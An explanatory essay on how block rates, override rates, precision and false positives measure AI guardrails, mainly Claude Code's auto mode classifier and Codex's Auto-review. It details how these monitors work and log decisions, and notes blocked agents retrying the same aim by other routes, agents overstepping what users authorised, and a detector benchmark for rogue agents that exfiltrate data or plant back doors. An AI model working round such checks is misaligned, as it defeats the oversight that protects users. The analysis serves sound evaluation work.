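# Block rates and override rates as measures of AI guardrail quality

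## How a guardrail produces the numbers

A guardrail is a check outside an AI system's main model that can stop, flag or hold a request, an answer or an action. The main model does the task, such as answering a customer, writing a program or operating a computer. The guardrail might be a list of forbidden commands, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block"), or a second large model with written instructions about what to refuse. A block is a guardrail's decision to stop something from going ahead. Organisations that run these systems judge their guardrails largely by counting blocks, mistaken blocks, and the times a person let a blocked item through.

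A guardrail can check input, such as a user's question or a web page, before it reaches the model, or check the model's answer before the user gets it. In agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools, a guardrail can also check an action after the model proposes it and before it runs. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have guardrails of this last kind, and both companies have published enough about the design for readers to follow a single action from proposal to log entry.

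### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests and shows a permission prompt, which the user approves or rejects. With auto mode switched on, a classifier makes most of those decisions instead. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

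Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of changes in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out the ones that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

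Before that, the agent will have read some files. Reading changes nothing, so the reading tools are on a fixed allowlist and the classifier never checks a read. An organisation that has switched on Claude Code's telemetry still gets an event for each read, called `tool_decision` in Anthropic's monitoring guide. Its main fields are the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. For a read the source is `config`, which means Claude Code decided without prompting anyone.

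Edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The log records these edits as accepts from `config`. It does the same for any command that matches an allow rule, a setting that lets a class of actions through without review. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every command beginning with "python", because they would let almost anything past the classifier.

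The branch deletion fits none of the exemptions, so it goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. Stage one answers only yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, stage two gets the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and its answer determines whether the action is blocked. The block rate for stage one alone is therefore much higher than the rate users experience.

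The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool outputs because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. A separate input-side probe scans the tool outputs, but a hit only adds a warning to the agent's context. Block counts do not include these flags.

Here the classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and the agent continues working. If the agent then tries two other ways of deleting the same branches, it can add two more blocks to the count, even though all three attempts had the same aim. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting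 the user. Under the original design, a run with no user present ended at that limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action, so it can accumulate more denials than the original design allowed.

The log entry for a denial does not show which rule or mode was responsible. Its list of sources has no value for the classifier, so the classifier's verdicts presumably appear under `config` with everything else that Claude Code decides by itself. By default, the entry also omits the text of the command. An organisation that wants the classifier's denials separately can attach a script to a `PermissionDenied` hook, which receives the exact input of each one, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Users see a list of recent denials on screen, but it leaves out actions that Claude Code denies without a verdict, which happens when the classifier's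 response is unusable or another safety check refuses the classifier's own request. Counts of the same week's blocks can therefore differ depending on whether they include those denials.

Once prompting resumes, the user's answers have their own labels. A one-time yes is `user_temporary`, a yes that saves an allow rule is `user_permanent`, and a no is `user_reject`. Dismissing the prompt without answering is `user_abort`, which Claude Code treats as a reject. Any action that runs to completion produces a second event, `tool_result`.

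### One action through Codex Auto-review

Codex starts the agent in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. The machine, not the model, enforces these limits. If the agent fixes a bug by editing files and running tests within the sandbox, nobody reviews those steps. Codex records a `codex.tool_result` event for each step, with its duration, whether it succeeded and a snippet of output. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the events and states that Codex exports them only if someone turns the export on.

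Now the agent tries to upload a crash report to an outside website. The sandbox blocks the connection, so the agent has to request permission to act outside it. A person would ordinarily answer the request, but with Auto-review switched on, Codex sends it to a separate reviewing agent. Nothing else about the sandbox changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that the reviewer is separate because training optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as another obstacle.

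The reviewer works from a compact transcript and the exact request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* specifies that the transcript includes relevant tool outputs, which auto mode's classifier does not get, and leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a rationale. Codex logs the decision and its source as `codex.tool_decision`. In March 2026, a change to the Codex code, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), gave the reviewer's approvals the source label `automated_reviewer`, separate from `user` and `config`. This small change is important because the approval rate (the share of permission prompts, or of actions sent for review, that end in approval) means little unless one knows whether a person or a machine did the approving.

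OpenAI's (2026) description of how it runs Codex internally mentions separate events for connections that the network proxy allows or denies. The attempted upload could therefore appear twice, as a network denial and as a reviewed request.

If the reviewer denies the upload, the agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row within that turn, or ten among the last fifty reviews. It reports timeouts to the agent separately, with a note that a timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

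After a denial, the user can enter `/approve` to open a list of up to ten recent denials and choose one action to retry once. Auto-review checks the retry with the user's approval as context, and can deny it again if policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. The user's "override" is therefore more like a strong recommendation than an order, and the number of `/approve` commands will somewhat exceed the number of denied actions that eventually ran. OpenAI's published list of representative events has no entry for the command, though Trębacz and colleagues monitor user overrides in production.

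Both designs deliberately let many actions through unexamined. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that the guardrail examines. In an illustrative OpenAI snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. Deciding which actions are relevant takes judgement, so a report that gives a coverage figure has to state which actions it counted.

### The four cells behind every rate

Suppose a guardrail examines 1,000 actions, and someone with perfect knowledge then sorts them into harmful and harmless. Ten are harmful, and the guardrail blocked eight of them. It also blocked 12 of the 990 harmless ones.

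| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A harmless action that the guardrail blocks is a false positive, and a harmful one that it lets through is a miss. The standard rates are all divisions of one number in this table by another:

| Rate | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful actions ÷ all actions | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
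| Block rate | blocks ÷ whatever counts as an opportunity to block (here, actions examined) | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Recall | harmful actions blocked ÷ all harmful actions | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | harmful actions allowed ÷ all harmful actions | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| False positive rate | harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions | 12 ÷ 990 = 1.2% |
| Precision | harmful actions blocked ÷ all blocks | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |

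The same 12 mistakes give a false positive rate of 1.2% and a precision of only 40%. A developer who looks at all the harmless actions sees that the guardrail rarely blocks them, while a user who looks only at the blocks sees that 60% were wrong. The two figures differ so much because of the base rate. There are 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a 1.2% error rate on the harmless actions produces more blocks than the harmful actions do. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because this guardrail is right about 986 actions out of 1,000, and one that never blocked anything would be right about 990.

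No live system has a person with perfect knowledge, so the log would show only that this guardrail blocked 20 actions and allowed 980. The log would be identical if the guardrail had blocked 20 harmless actions and allowed all ten harmful ones, or if there had been 20 harmful actions and it had blocked them all. Recall would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the block rate would be 2% in both.

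To fill the four cells, someone has to judge independently which actions were harmful. That takes little work for the blocked actions, since there are only 20 in this example. The allowed actions are harder to review because only two of the 980 are harmful, and a reviewer who checks 100 of them at random will miss both about four times in five.

The log entry alone is also not enough to make this judgement, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user asked for. When Anthropic re-graded flagged sessions for its August announcement, a model scored each one on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. At OpenAI, an AI triage agent reviews the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions behind a security alert. It passes its analysis to the security team, who separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from the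 cases that need escalation. In both companies a model makes the first judgement, so the cells have their own error rate.

The other way to get labels is to assemble cases whose answers are already known. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate on ordinary employee traffic and its miss rates on separate collections of dangerous actions. That is reasonable, but because the rates come from different datasets, readers can't calculate precision from them without also knowing the base rate of dangerous actions in real use.

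### Three decisions that people call overrides

The word "override" covers at least three things a person can do, and the evidence they give about a guardrail points in different directions.

An override, in the strict sense, is a person's decision to let an action go ahead after the guardrail has stopped it. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of blocks or warnings that a person could have overridden. In Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes soft rules, which a user's explicit request can clear, from hard rules, which it cannot, so blocks under hard rules do not belong in the divisor. Even under a soft rule, the request has to be specific. Anthropic gives the example that "you can force-push" clears nothing, because it does not name the branch. A user who gives up on persuading the classifier can leave auto mode and have the agent run the command there. Claude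 Code then logs a `permission_mode_changed` event, and a count of released blocks will miss this override, although it is one in the ordinary sense.

Approving a permission prompt is different from releasing a block. In manual mode, the prompt appears because that type of action always needs an answer, and no check has found anything wrong with it. The corresponding measure is the approval rate, and here the approver is a person. The two acts can look the same in the data. When auto mode falls back to prompting after three denials, a user who approves the blocked action is releasing a block, but the event gets the same label, `user_temporary`, as a routine approval.

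Finally, a person can interrupt the agent partway through something the guardrail allowed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers a study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let more actions through automatically and also interrupt more often. An interruption may point to a miss by the guardrail, whereas a released block may point to a false positive. Interruptions don't count toward the override rate because there was no block to override, and the permission log has already recorded the interrupted action as accepted.

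## What a block rate measures, and how the denominator changes it

Every block stops either a harmful action or a harmless one, so a block rate is the sum of two parts: the harmful actions blocked and the harmless actions blocked, each as a share of all actions. In terms of the rates defined earlier:

block rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For the 1,000 actions in the earlier table, this comes to 1% × 80% + 99% × 1.21% = 0.8% + 1.2% = 2%. A log shows only the total, and many combinations of the three quantities on the right give the same total.

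### Two guardrails that both block 483 actions

When Anthropic tested auto mode, the classifier blocked 83% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Its false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. Suppose guardrail A has those two rates and examines 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful (an assumed base rate of 0.1%). Guardrail B, invented for comparison, misses most harmful actions and has a slightly higher false positive rate.

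| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.463% |
| Harmful actions blocked | 83 | 20 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 400 | 463 |
| Total blocks | 483 | 483 |
| Harmful actions let through | 17 | 80 |

Both guardrails have a block rate of 0.483%, but B lets through nearly five times as many harmful actions. Most of the blocks are mistakes in both cases, which is normal when harmful actions are this rare. With the same traffic, a guardrail with this block rate could catch anywhere from none to all of the harmful actions. Its false positive rate would be 0.483% if it caught none and 0.383% if it caught all of them, a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. A guardrail that blocked 483 actions at random would also have this block rate, and on average it would stop about half of one harmful action.

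Labels for the actions make it easy to separate A from B. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI systems that review code changes, reports balanced agreement, which is the average of the share of wrong patches the reviewer rejects and the share of correct patches it accepts. The equivalent for guardrails is the average of recall and the share of harmless actions let through, and on this measure A scores 91% and B scores 60%. Balanced agreement does not depend on the mix of cases, whereas the common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changes with the share of wrong patches.

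Balanced agreement, however, gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. In the example, a point of recall is one harmful action and a point of false positives is 999 mistaken blocks. An organisation probably doesn't value those equally, so it would do better to look at the two rates separately.

### When only the traffic changes

Rearranging the formula shows how the block rate responds to traffic:

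block rate = false positive rate + base rate × (recall − false positive rate)

The bracket is Youden's J, a standard statistic. For guardrail A it is 0.826, so each extra percentage point of harmful traffic adds about 0.83 points to the block rate. With no change to the guardrail, A's block rate rises from 0.483% to 1.23% if harmful actions go from 0.1% to 1% of the traffic, and falls to 0.408% if they drop to 0.01%.

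Each of these changes has another possible explanation. With the traffic unchanged, the block rate would fall to 0.408% if A's recall dropped from 83% to about 9%, and it could rise to 1.23% if the false positive rate almost tripled, to 1.14%. So a change in the block rate is not by itself evidence about quality. If a team sees fewer blocks after a new model arrives, the agent may be behaving better, or the guardrail may no longer be detecting what the agent does wrong.

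The false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless actions, because some look more dangerous than others. Suppose 98% of a team's harmless actions are routine commands and 2% are deployments and clean-ups. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.2% of the routine commands and 10% of the deployments and clean-ups, the overall false positive rate is about 0.4%. In the week of a release, deployments and clean-ups double to 4% of harmless actions, and the rate rises to about 0.6% even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

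Something like this is likely in Claude Code. Anthropic says that auto mode by default blocks production deploys, force-pushes and commands that would discard uncommitted changes. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes that the default rules would have allowed, until the user lifts the restriction. A team that writes cautious instructions can therefore have a higher block rate than a careless team doing the same work.

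Software updates can also change the denominator. From version 2.1.222, the classifier reviews messages that one agent sends to another, in addition to what it reviewed before. Messages between agents working together in the same session are allowed by default, so a team that uses many agents gains many reviewed items that nearly always pass. The team's block rate per reviewed action falls, even if the classifier judges every shell command as before.

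### Out of 720, or out of 10,000

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it received and denied 7. Those 7 denials are 0.97% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions.

OpenAI reported two approval rates that differ by the same choice of denominator, 99.1% for requests to act outside the sandbox and an "effective" 99.93% for all actions. Any actual approvals came from an automated reviewer. But in the snapshot, 93% of the actions counted as approved in the 99.93% figure were not reviewed at all, because the sandbox already permitted them.

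Dividing by 720 measures how strict the reviewer is with the requests it receives. Someone editing the reviewer's instructions needs this number, since including the sandboxed actions would dilute the effect of any change. Dividing by 10,000 measures how often the reviewer blocks the agent across all its actions, which matters to a developer deciding whether the system is tolerable to work with. The developer may care even more about how often the agent stops and waits for a person. In the snapshot, that happened 3 times, because the agent found a safer alternative after the other 4 denials. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions, so the reduction is 240-fold, in line with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200-fold.

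The two rates also change for different reasons. If the agent read far more files before starting work, bringing the total to 20,000 actions with the same 720 requests, the rate over all actions would halve to 0.035% and the rate per review would stay at 0.97%. An allow rule that took routine requests out of review would leave the rate over all actions unchanged but raise the rate per review, because fewer than 720 requests would be reviewed.

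The snapshot doesn't exactly match the reported percentages. Six denials out of 720 give an approval rate of 99.2% and seven give 99.0%, so no whole number of denials gives the reported 99.1%. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and rounding alone could explain the difference.

A bigger uncertainty is what the 99.1% was a percentage of. The results table lists it as the approval rate on real requests to leave the sandbox, but the accompanying text describes a comparison "against user-approved queries" from March 2026. If the sample contained only requests that users had already approved, the remaining 0.9% is the share of those approvals that Auto-review would have overturned. That is closer to a false positive rate than to a block rate, assuming the users' approvals were correct. The sample also wouldn't include any requests that users had refused.

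A block rate also depends on what counts as one action. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier treats several shell commands joined into one line as a single action. An agent that runs the same commands one at a time produces several. With an option called Code Mode, the classifier reviews a whole piece of code once before the code runs and does not review the tool calls inside it. Comparing block rates between two agents, or between two versions of one agent, requires some assurance that they divide their work into actions of similar size.

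### Actions, sessions and users

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives figures for two of Anthropic's customers. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer had built a prototype guardrail that approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent anything sensitive to a person. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, roughly 10% of session transcripts included an auto mode denial. Both rates are about 10%, but Nuro's is the share of actions the guardrail didn't approve, and Gusto's is the share of sessions with at least one denial.

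The difference is large because a session contains many actions that the guardrail could block. If each reviewed action has the same chance *p* of being blocked, independent of the others, then the chance of at least one block in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A guardrail that blocked 10% of actions would therefore block at least one action in about 94% of 26-action sessions.

The same formula can be applied to false blocks alone. With auto mode's published false positive rate of 0.4%, and assuming that a user runs five sessions a day with 26 reviewed harmless actions in each:

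| What is counted | Reviewed actions | Chance of at least one false block |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.4% |
| One session | 26 | 9.9% |
| One user over one day | 130 | 41% |
| One user over 20 working days | 2,600 | over 99.9% |

All four rows describe one guardrail with one error rate. A vendor could advertise the top row and a critic could complain about the bottom one, and both would be accurate. The share of users blocked at least once is meaningless without a stated period, because over a long enough period it reaches nearly 100% for any guardrail that makes mistakes. Counts per user are more useful for finding where blocks are concentrated. If two people account for most of a company's denials, the cause is probably their work or their configuration, which a company-wide average would hide.

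Sessions are the most awkward of these units, because software and researchers define them differently. According to Anthropic, the `/clear` command in Claude Code starts a new session identifier, while resuming an old session keeps the existing one. A developer who resumes the same conversation all week therefore produces one long session, which is much more likely to contain a denial than any of the short sessions produced by a colleague who clears the conversation between tasks. Claude Code's session counter also goes up when someone opens its dashboard of running agents. These entries aren't conversations, so they have to be removed before calculating a rate.

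*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of agents working on public GitHub repositories, mostly GitHub's Copilot agents rather than Claude Code. In the paper, a session is one execution of an agent, and a task is all the executions on one assignment. Other studies often call the whole task a session. The agents made about 46 tool calls per session, 37% of them to the shell, which works out to about 17 shell calls per session and 29 per task. If a guardrail with a 0.4% false positive rate reviewed every shell call, it would wrongly block at least one call in about 7% of sessions as *AgentLogs* defines them, but in about 11% if a session means a whole task.

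Subagents (helper agents to which the main agent delegates part of a task) raise the same difficulty. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from developers who had opted in to logging, and found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Counting each subagent as its own session would add many short sessions to the denominator. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that optimise low-level code, counts a subagent's tool calls separately but attributes them to the parent session. This is useful for measuring a guardrail because a denial inside a subagent is still attributed to the work the user asked for.

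### Could false blocks alone produce Gusto's 10%?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it cited the Gusto figure as "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Gusto identified the denials by analyzing its own transcripts since mid-May 2026. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Vorwerck's article gives the number of sessions, the number of actions reviewed in each, or the results of any check on whether the denials were right.

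In the table above, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of a false block at a false positive rate of 0.4%. Gusto could therefore have seen its figure even if the classifier had not stopped any harmful actions. This calculation is not Anthropic's or Gusto's, and it depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that 26 reviewed actions per session is realistic. Baumann and colleagues recorded almost 2 million tool calls in almost 18,000 sessions, or about 111 per session, and roughly 50 of those were shell commands. Auto mode doesn't review commands that only read, so some of the 50 would skip the classifier. Leaving out all git commands and all the shell's file commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, still leaves about 26 per session. Those exclusions are surely too broad, since some of the excluded commands delete files or push code. But these developers were early adopters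 who may work differently from Gusto's staff, one of whom told Vorwerck that his sessions last about twenty minutes.

Using the average session length also overstates the share of sessions with a false block when session lengths vary. Suppose nine sessions in ten have 5 reviewed actions and the tenth has 215. The average is still 26, but about 58% of the long sessions and only 2% of the short ones would contain at least one false block, or about 7.6% of all sessions.

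Assuming that false blocks are independent also makes the estimate of 26 actions too low. An agent that works with a server the classifier doesn't recognise may have several commands in a row blocked for the same reason. If false blocks always came in pairs, it would take about 53 reviewed actions per session, rather than 26, for 10% of sessions to have a false block.

Gusto's false positive rate is unknown. Anthropic measured 0.4% on its own employees' work, with an earlier version of the classifier. If Gusto's rate were 0.1%, false blocks would affect only about 2.6% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions, and most of the 10% would need another explanation. But Anthropic's figure might understate the rate per reviewed action. Anthropic described its 10,000 test cases as tool calls and did not specify whether they included file reads and other calls that skip the classifier. If half of them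 skipped it, the rate per reviewed action would be 0.8%, and 13 reviewed actions per session would be enough to explain the 10%.

None of this shows that Gusto's denials were mistakes, and perhaps most of them were correct. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when the classifier stopped him, the agent had been drifting from his request and the block made sense. His account is a small piece of direct evidence, but it is more relevant to whether the denials were correct than the 10% session figure is. Like the block rate it comes from, the session figure can be the same for guardrails that differ widely in recall. Guardrails A and B, with recalls of 83% and 20%, would each produce a denial in about 12% of sessions with 26 reviewed actions.

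The claim about legitimate tasks doesn't follow either, because the share of sessions with a denial is the same whether those sessions lost a few seconds or a whole afternoon.

### Retries and distinct attempts

One advantage of using the share of sessions with at least one denial is that further denials in the same session can't increase it. Blocked agents often try again, as in the earlier example of the branch deletion, and these retries can inflate a plain count of blocks.

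Sometimes the designers want the agent to retry. Auto mode blocks a forced delete if the target is a variable whose value the classifier can't see, because it can't tell what the command would remove. According to Anthropic, the block clears if the agent runs the command again with the actual path written out. The log then has one block and one approval for a single intended deletion, which went ahead. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to "a single retry". If so, most false positives do little harm, but an organisation that adds up blocks will count a problem that lasted a few seconds the same as one that ended the task.

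Retries inflate the total by an amount that depends on the agent. Suppose an agent pursues the same aim again after 80% of blocks, and the guardrail blocks half of those retries. Each block then has a 40% chance of being followed by another. If the system stops the sequence after three consecutive blocks, as auto mode does when a user is present, each blocked aim produces 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 blocks on average. An agent that always retries, and whose retries the guardrail blocks 80% of the time, produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. Replacing the first agent with the second would raise the number of blocks by more than half, even if the guardrail stayed the same and the second agent attempted no new kinds of dangerous action.

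Counting distinct attempts avoids this. The first step is to remove records that aren't separate decisions. The same tool call can appear both in the main transcript and in a later summary of it, so *Ask, Don't Equip* removes duplicate calls by their identifier. Claude Code's events have a suitable identifier, `tool_use_id`. This step doesn't remove retries, since each one is a new call.

A block rate should also exclude denials caused by a technical failure. Anthropic logs the classifier's verdict for Cowork, another of its agent products, in a separate field with four values: "allow", "block", "no_verdict" for a check that ran without a usable result, and "unavailable" for a check that couldn't run or finish. The agent can't proceed in either of the last two cases, but the classifier hasn't judged the action dangerous. A check that fails partway through can also be recorded as "block",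 so the field doesn't separate out every failure. Anthropic refers readers to Claude Code's documentation for the meaning of these values, which suggests that recent versions of Claude Code record them too.

The remaining calls then need grouping by what the agent was trying to achieve. Claude Code gives every event a `prompt.id` that links it to the user's most recent request. Grouping by that alone would put two unrelated blocks from one request together, and would split a single aim in two if the user typed "try again" halfway through. A better grouping also uses the target, such as the branch, folder or website. To record the target, the organisation must turn on logging of command details, which Anthropic leaves off by default.

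The allowed calls also need to be grouped by aim, or the numerator will count aims while the denominator counts calls. Suppose a guardrail reviews 1,000 calls and blocks 12, and the 12 blocks come from five aims. For three of those aims, the agent eventually got a revised command through. If every other allowed call had its own aim, there were 990 aims in total. The guardrail therefore blocked 1.2% of calls, blocked the agent at least once on 0.5% of aims, and prevented 0.2% of aims from going ahead. The 0.5% figure is probably the best for comparing guardrails, because it depends least on how persistent the agent is. The 0.2% figure is closer to what the user notices, though aims that the agent achieved by a different and safer route should be counted separately, as in OpenAI's snapshot.

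## How false positives are counted, and who decides what was false

After the blocks are grouped, someone has to decide which were mistakes and what to divide the number of mistakes by. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that were blocked. People often also use the name for the share of blocks that were wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate and which equals one minus precision.

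Guardrail A from the earlier example has a statistical false positive rate of 0.4%, but 400 of its 483 blocks, or about 83%, were wrong. (Its recall is also 83%, by coincidence.) A manager who hears "0.4% false positives" could wrongly conclude that nearly every block was justified.

### Precision at three base rates

Unlike the false positive rate, precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful:

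precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table applies auto mode's published rates, 83% recall and 0.4% false positives, to a million examined actions.

| Base rate | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

From each row to the next, the number of correct blocks falls by a factor of ten, while the number of mistaken blocks hardly changes because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every row. Precision is 50% when about one action in 210 is harmful.

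When harmful actions are rare, better recall raises precision only slightly. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect recall would raise precision from 17% to 20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29%. To reach 90% precision at its original recall, the guardrail could mistakenly block only one in nearly 11,000 harmless actions.

Sending the guardrail fewer harmless actions also raises precision. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. Suppose ten of the 10,000 were harmful and all ten reached the reviewer. The reviewer's base rate would then be 1.4% instead of 0.1%, and a reviewer with auto mode's two rates would have a precision of about 75%. In practice, its false positive rate would probably be higher than 0.4%, because the actions that reach it look riskier than the rest.

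### Two published cases

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation for detectors that watch coding agents for rogue behaviour, such as sending out private data or installing a back door. Its main test collection has 7,935 runs, of which 8.1% are rogue. The best detector, a language model that judges each step, flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones in a smaller separate test, which gives a precision of 60% at a base rate of 8.1%. A detector made of 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of rogue runs and 77.8% of clean ones, for a precision of 8.9%.

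Felicia and colleagues consider 8.1% conservative because other published tests report failure rates of 24% and above. But some of those tests were designed to provoke failures, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary work goes wrong. If one run in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct. The 5.6% false positive rate is also uncertain, since it comes from six alerts on 108 clean runs. Each of those runs had the same task as a rogue run, but most of the 7,935 runs are unrelated harmless work, and the judge might do better or worse on them.

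Precision also depends on whether the label applies to a whole run or to one step. An alert on a rogue run counts as correct in these figures even if it comes before the agent has done anything wrong. More than three-quarters of the pattern detector's alerts on rogue runs came that early. Counting them as false lowers its precision from 8.9% to about 2%. The judge was early in only 7% of its detections, so the same change lowers its precision from 60% to 56%.

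*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which false alarms far outnumbered real failures. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, uses language models as evaluators. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or a discriminatory answer. The evaluators flag answers afterwards rather than blocking them, so that analysts can decide whether the product needs changing.

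The team ran 21 evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases and got 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. After the team changed the evaluators' instructions, models and voting rules, the same cases produced 88 flags, 43 of them real, for a precision of 49%. Across the 52,122 individual checks (21 evaluators times 2,482 cases), the statistical false positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%, but about half of the flags were still wrong.

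The same thing seems to have happened outside the test set. The team had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, and it failed to corroborate 94% of them. The disagreement doesn't prove that the first model was wrong, but an analyst reviewing those failures would probably have found few real problems.

All of these figures depend on someone's judgment of which items were harmless. Teams usually get that judgment in one of four ways, and each tends to bias the result.

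### Treating production traffic as harmless

The easiest way to count false positives is to assume that almost everything users send is harmless and count every block as a mistake. Anthropic came close to this when it measured refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

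In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls this a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines the figure as the proportion of queries refused and describes no step that separates harmful queries from harmless ones, so it is a block rate.

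As an estimate of false positives, a block rate can only be too high, because it counts correct blocks as mistakes. However the refusals would have been labeled, the classifiers wrongly refused at most one query in 2,000, and a product team worried about annoying its users may not need to know more. But the block rate doesn't measure precision, the share of refusals that were correct. If one query in 10,000 was a real request for weapons help and the classifiers caught every such request, a fifth of the refusals were correct. If there were five such requests in 10,000 queries, every refusal could have been correct.

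The 87% drop also compares two different measures. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% was the share of queries that the classifiers flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also list production refusal rates for four systems, and their version of the previous generation has a rate of 0.073%, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantages over those two were that it used less compute and resisted attacks better.

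Assuming that traffic is harmless is reasonable for a guardrail against weapons of mass destruction, since very few people ask about them. The assumption is much weaker for a guardrail that covers many kinds of risk. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that covers 29 categories of risk, from explosives to insults and unlicensed financial advice. Its six main versions blocked between 7.0% and 9.6% of the queries in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The paper treats these queries as harmless and doesn't describe filtering out any harmful ones. Some users presumably did ask for things that PGuard is meant to stop, so an unknown share of the blocks were correct.

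### Treating what users approved as harmless

For coding agents, there is often a record of what users allowed. Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate may come from a sample of requests that users had already approved. If so, each of the remaining 0.9% counts as a false positive because a user had approved it.

Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to doubt that word. One danger of manual approval they list is that users approve commands "without fully understanding the consequences", through lack of expertise, fatigue or both. (A later section covers the evidence on approval by habit.) Suppose five of 1,000 approved requests were dangerous and the user didn't notice. Auto-review denied about 90% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests, so it might deny four or five of these. About half of its nine denials would then be correct, although the test counts all nine as errors.

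Such a sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the requests that users refused, some of which were probably harmless but looked alarming. Auto-review may well deny the same requests, so its false positive rate on all harmless requests could be higher than 0.9%. It is hard to guess which bias is larger. An independent reviewer could at least deal with the first bias by judging the disputed requests, of which there would be nine in a sample of 1,000.

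This kind of test also can't distinguish a good reviewer from a lax one, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore reports the figure alongside separate tests on dangerous actions.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Researchers have also built test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The labels are more reliable than those from live traffic because the researchers chose each prompt to be harmless. But they also chose prompts likely to cause mistakes, so the block rate is much higher than on ordinary requests.

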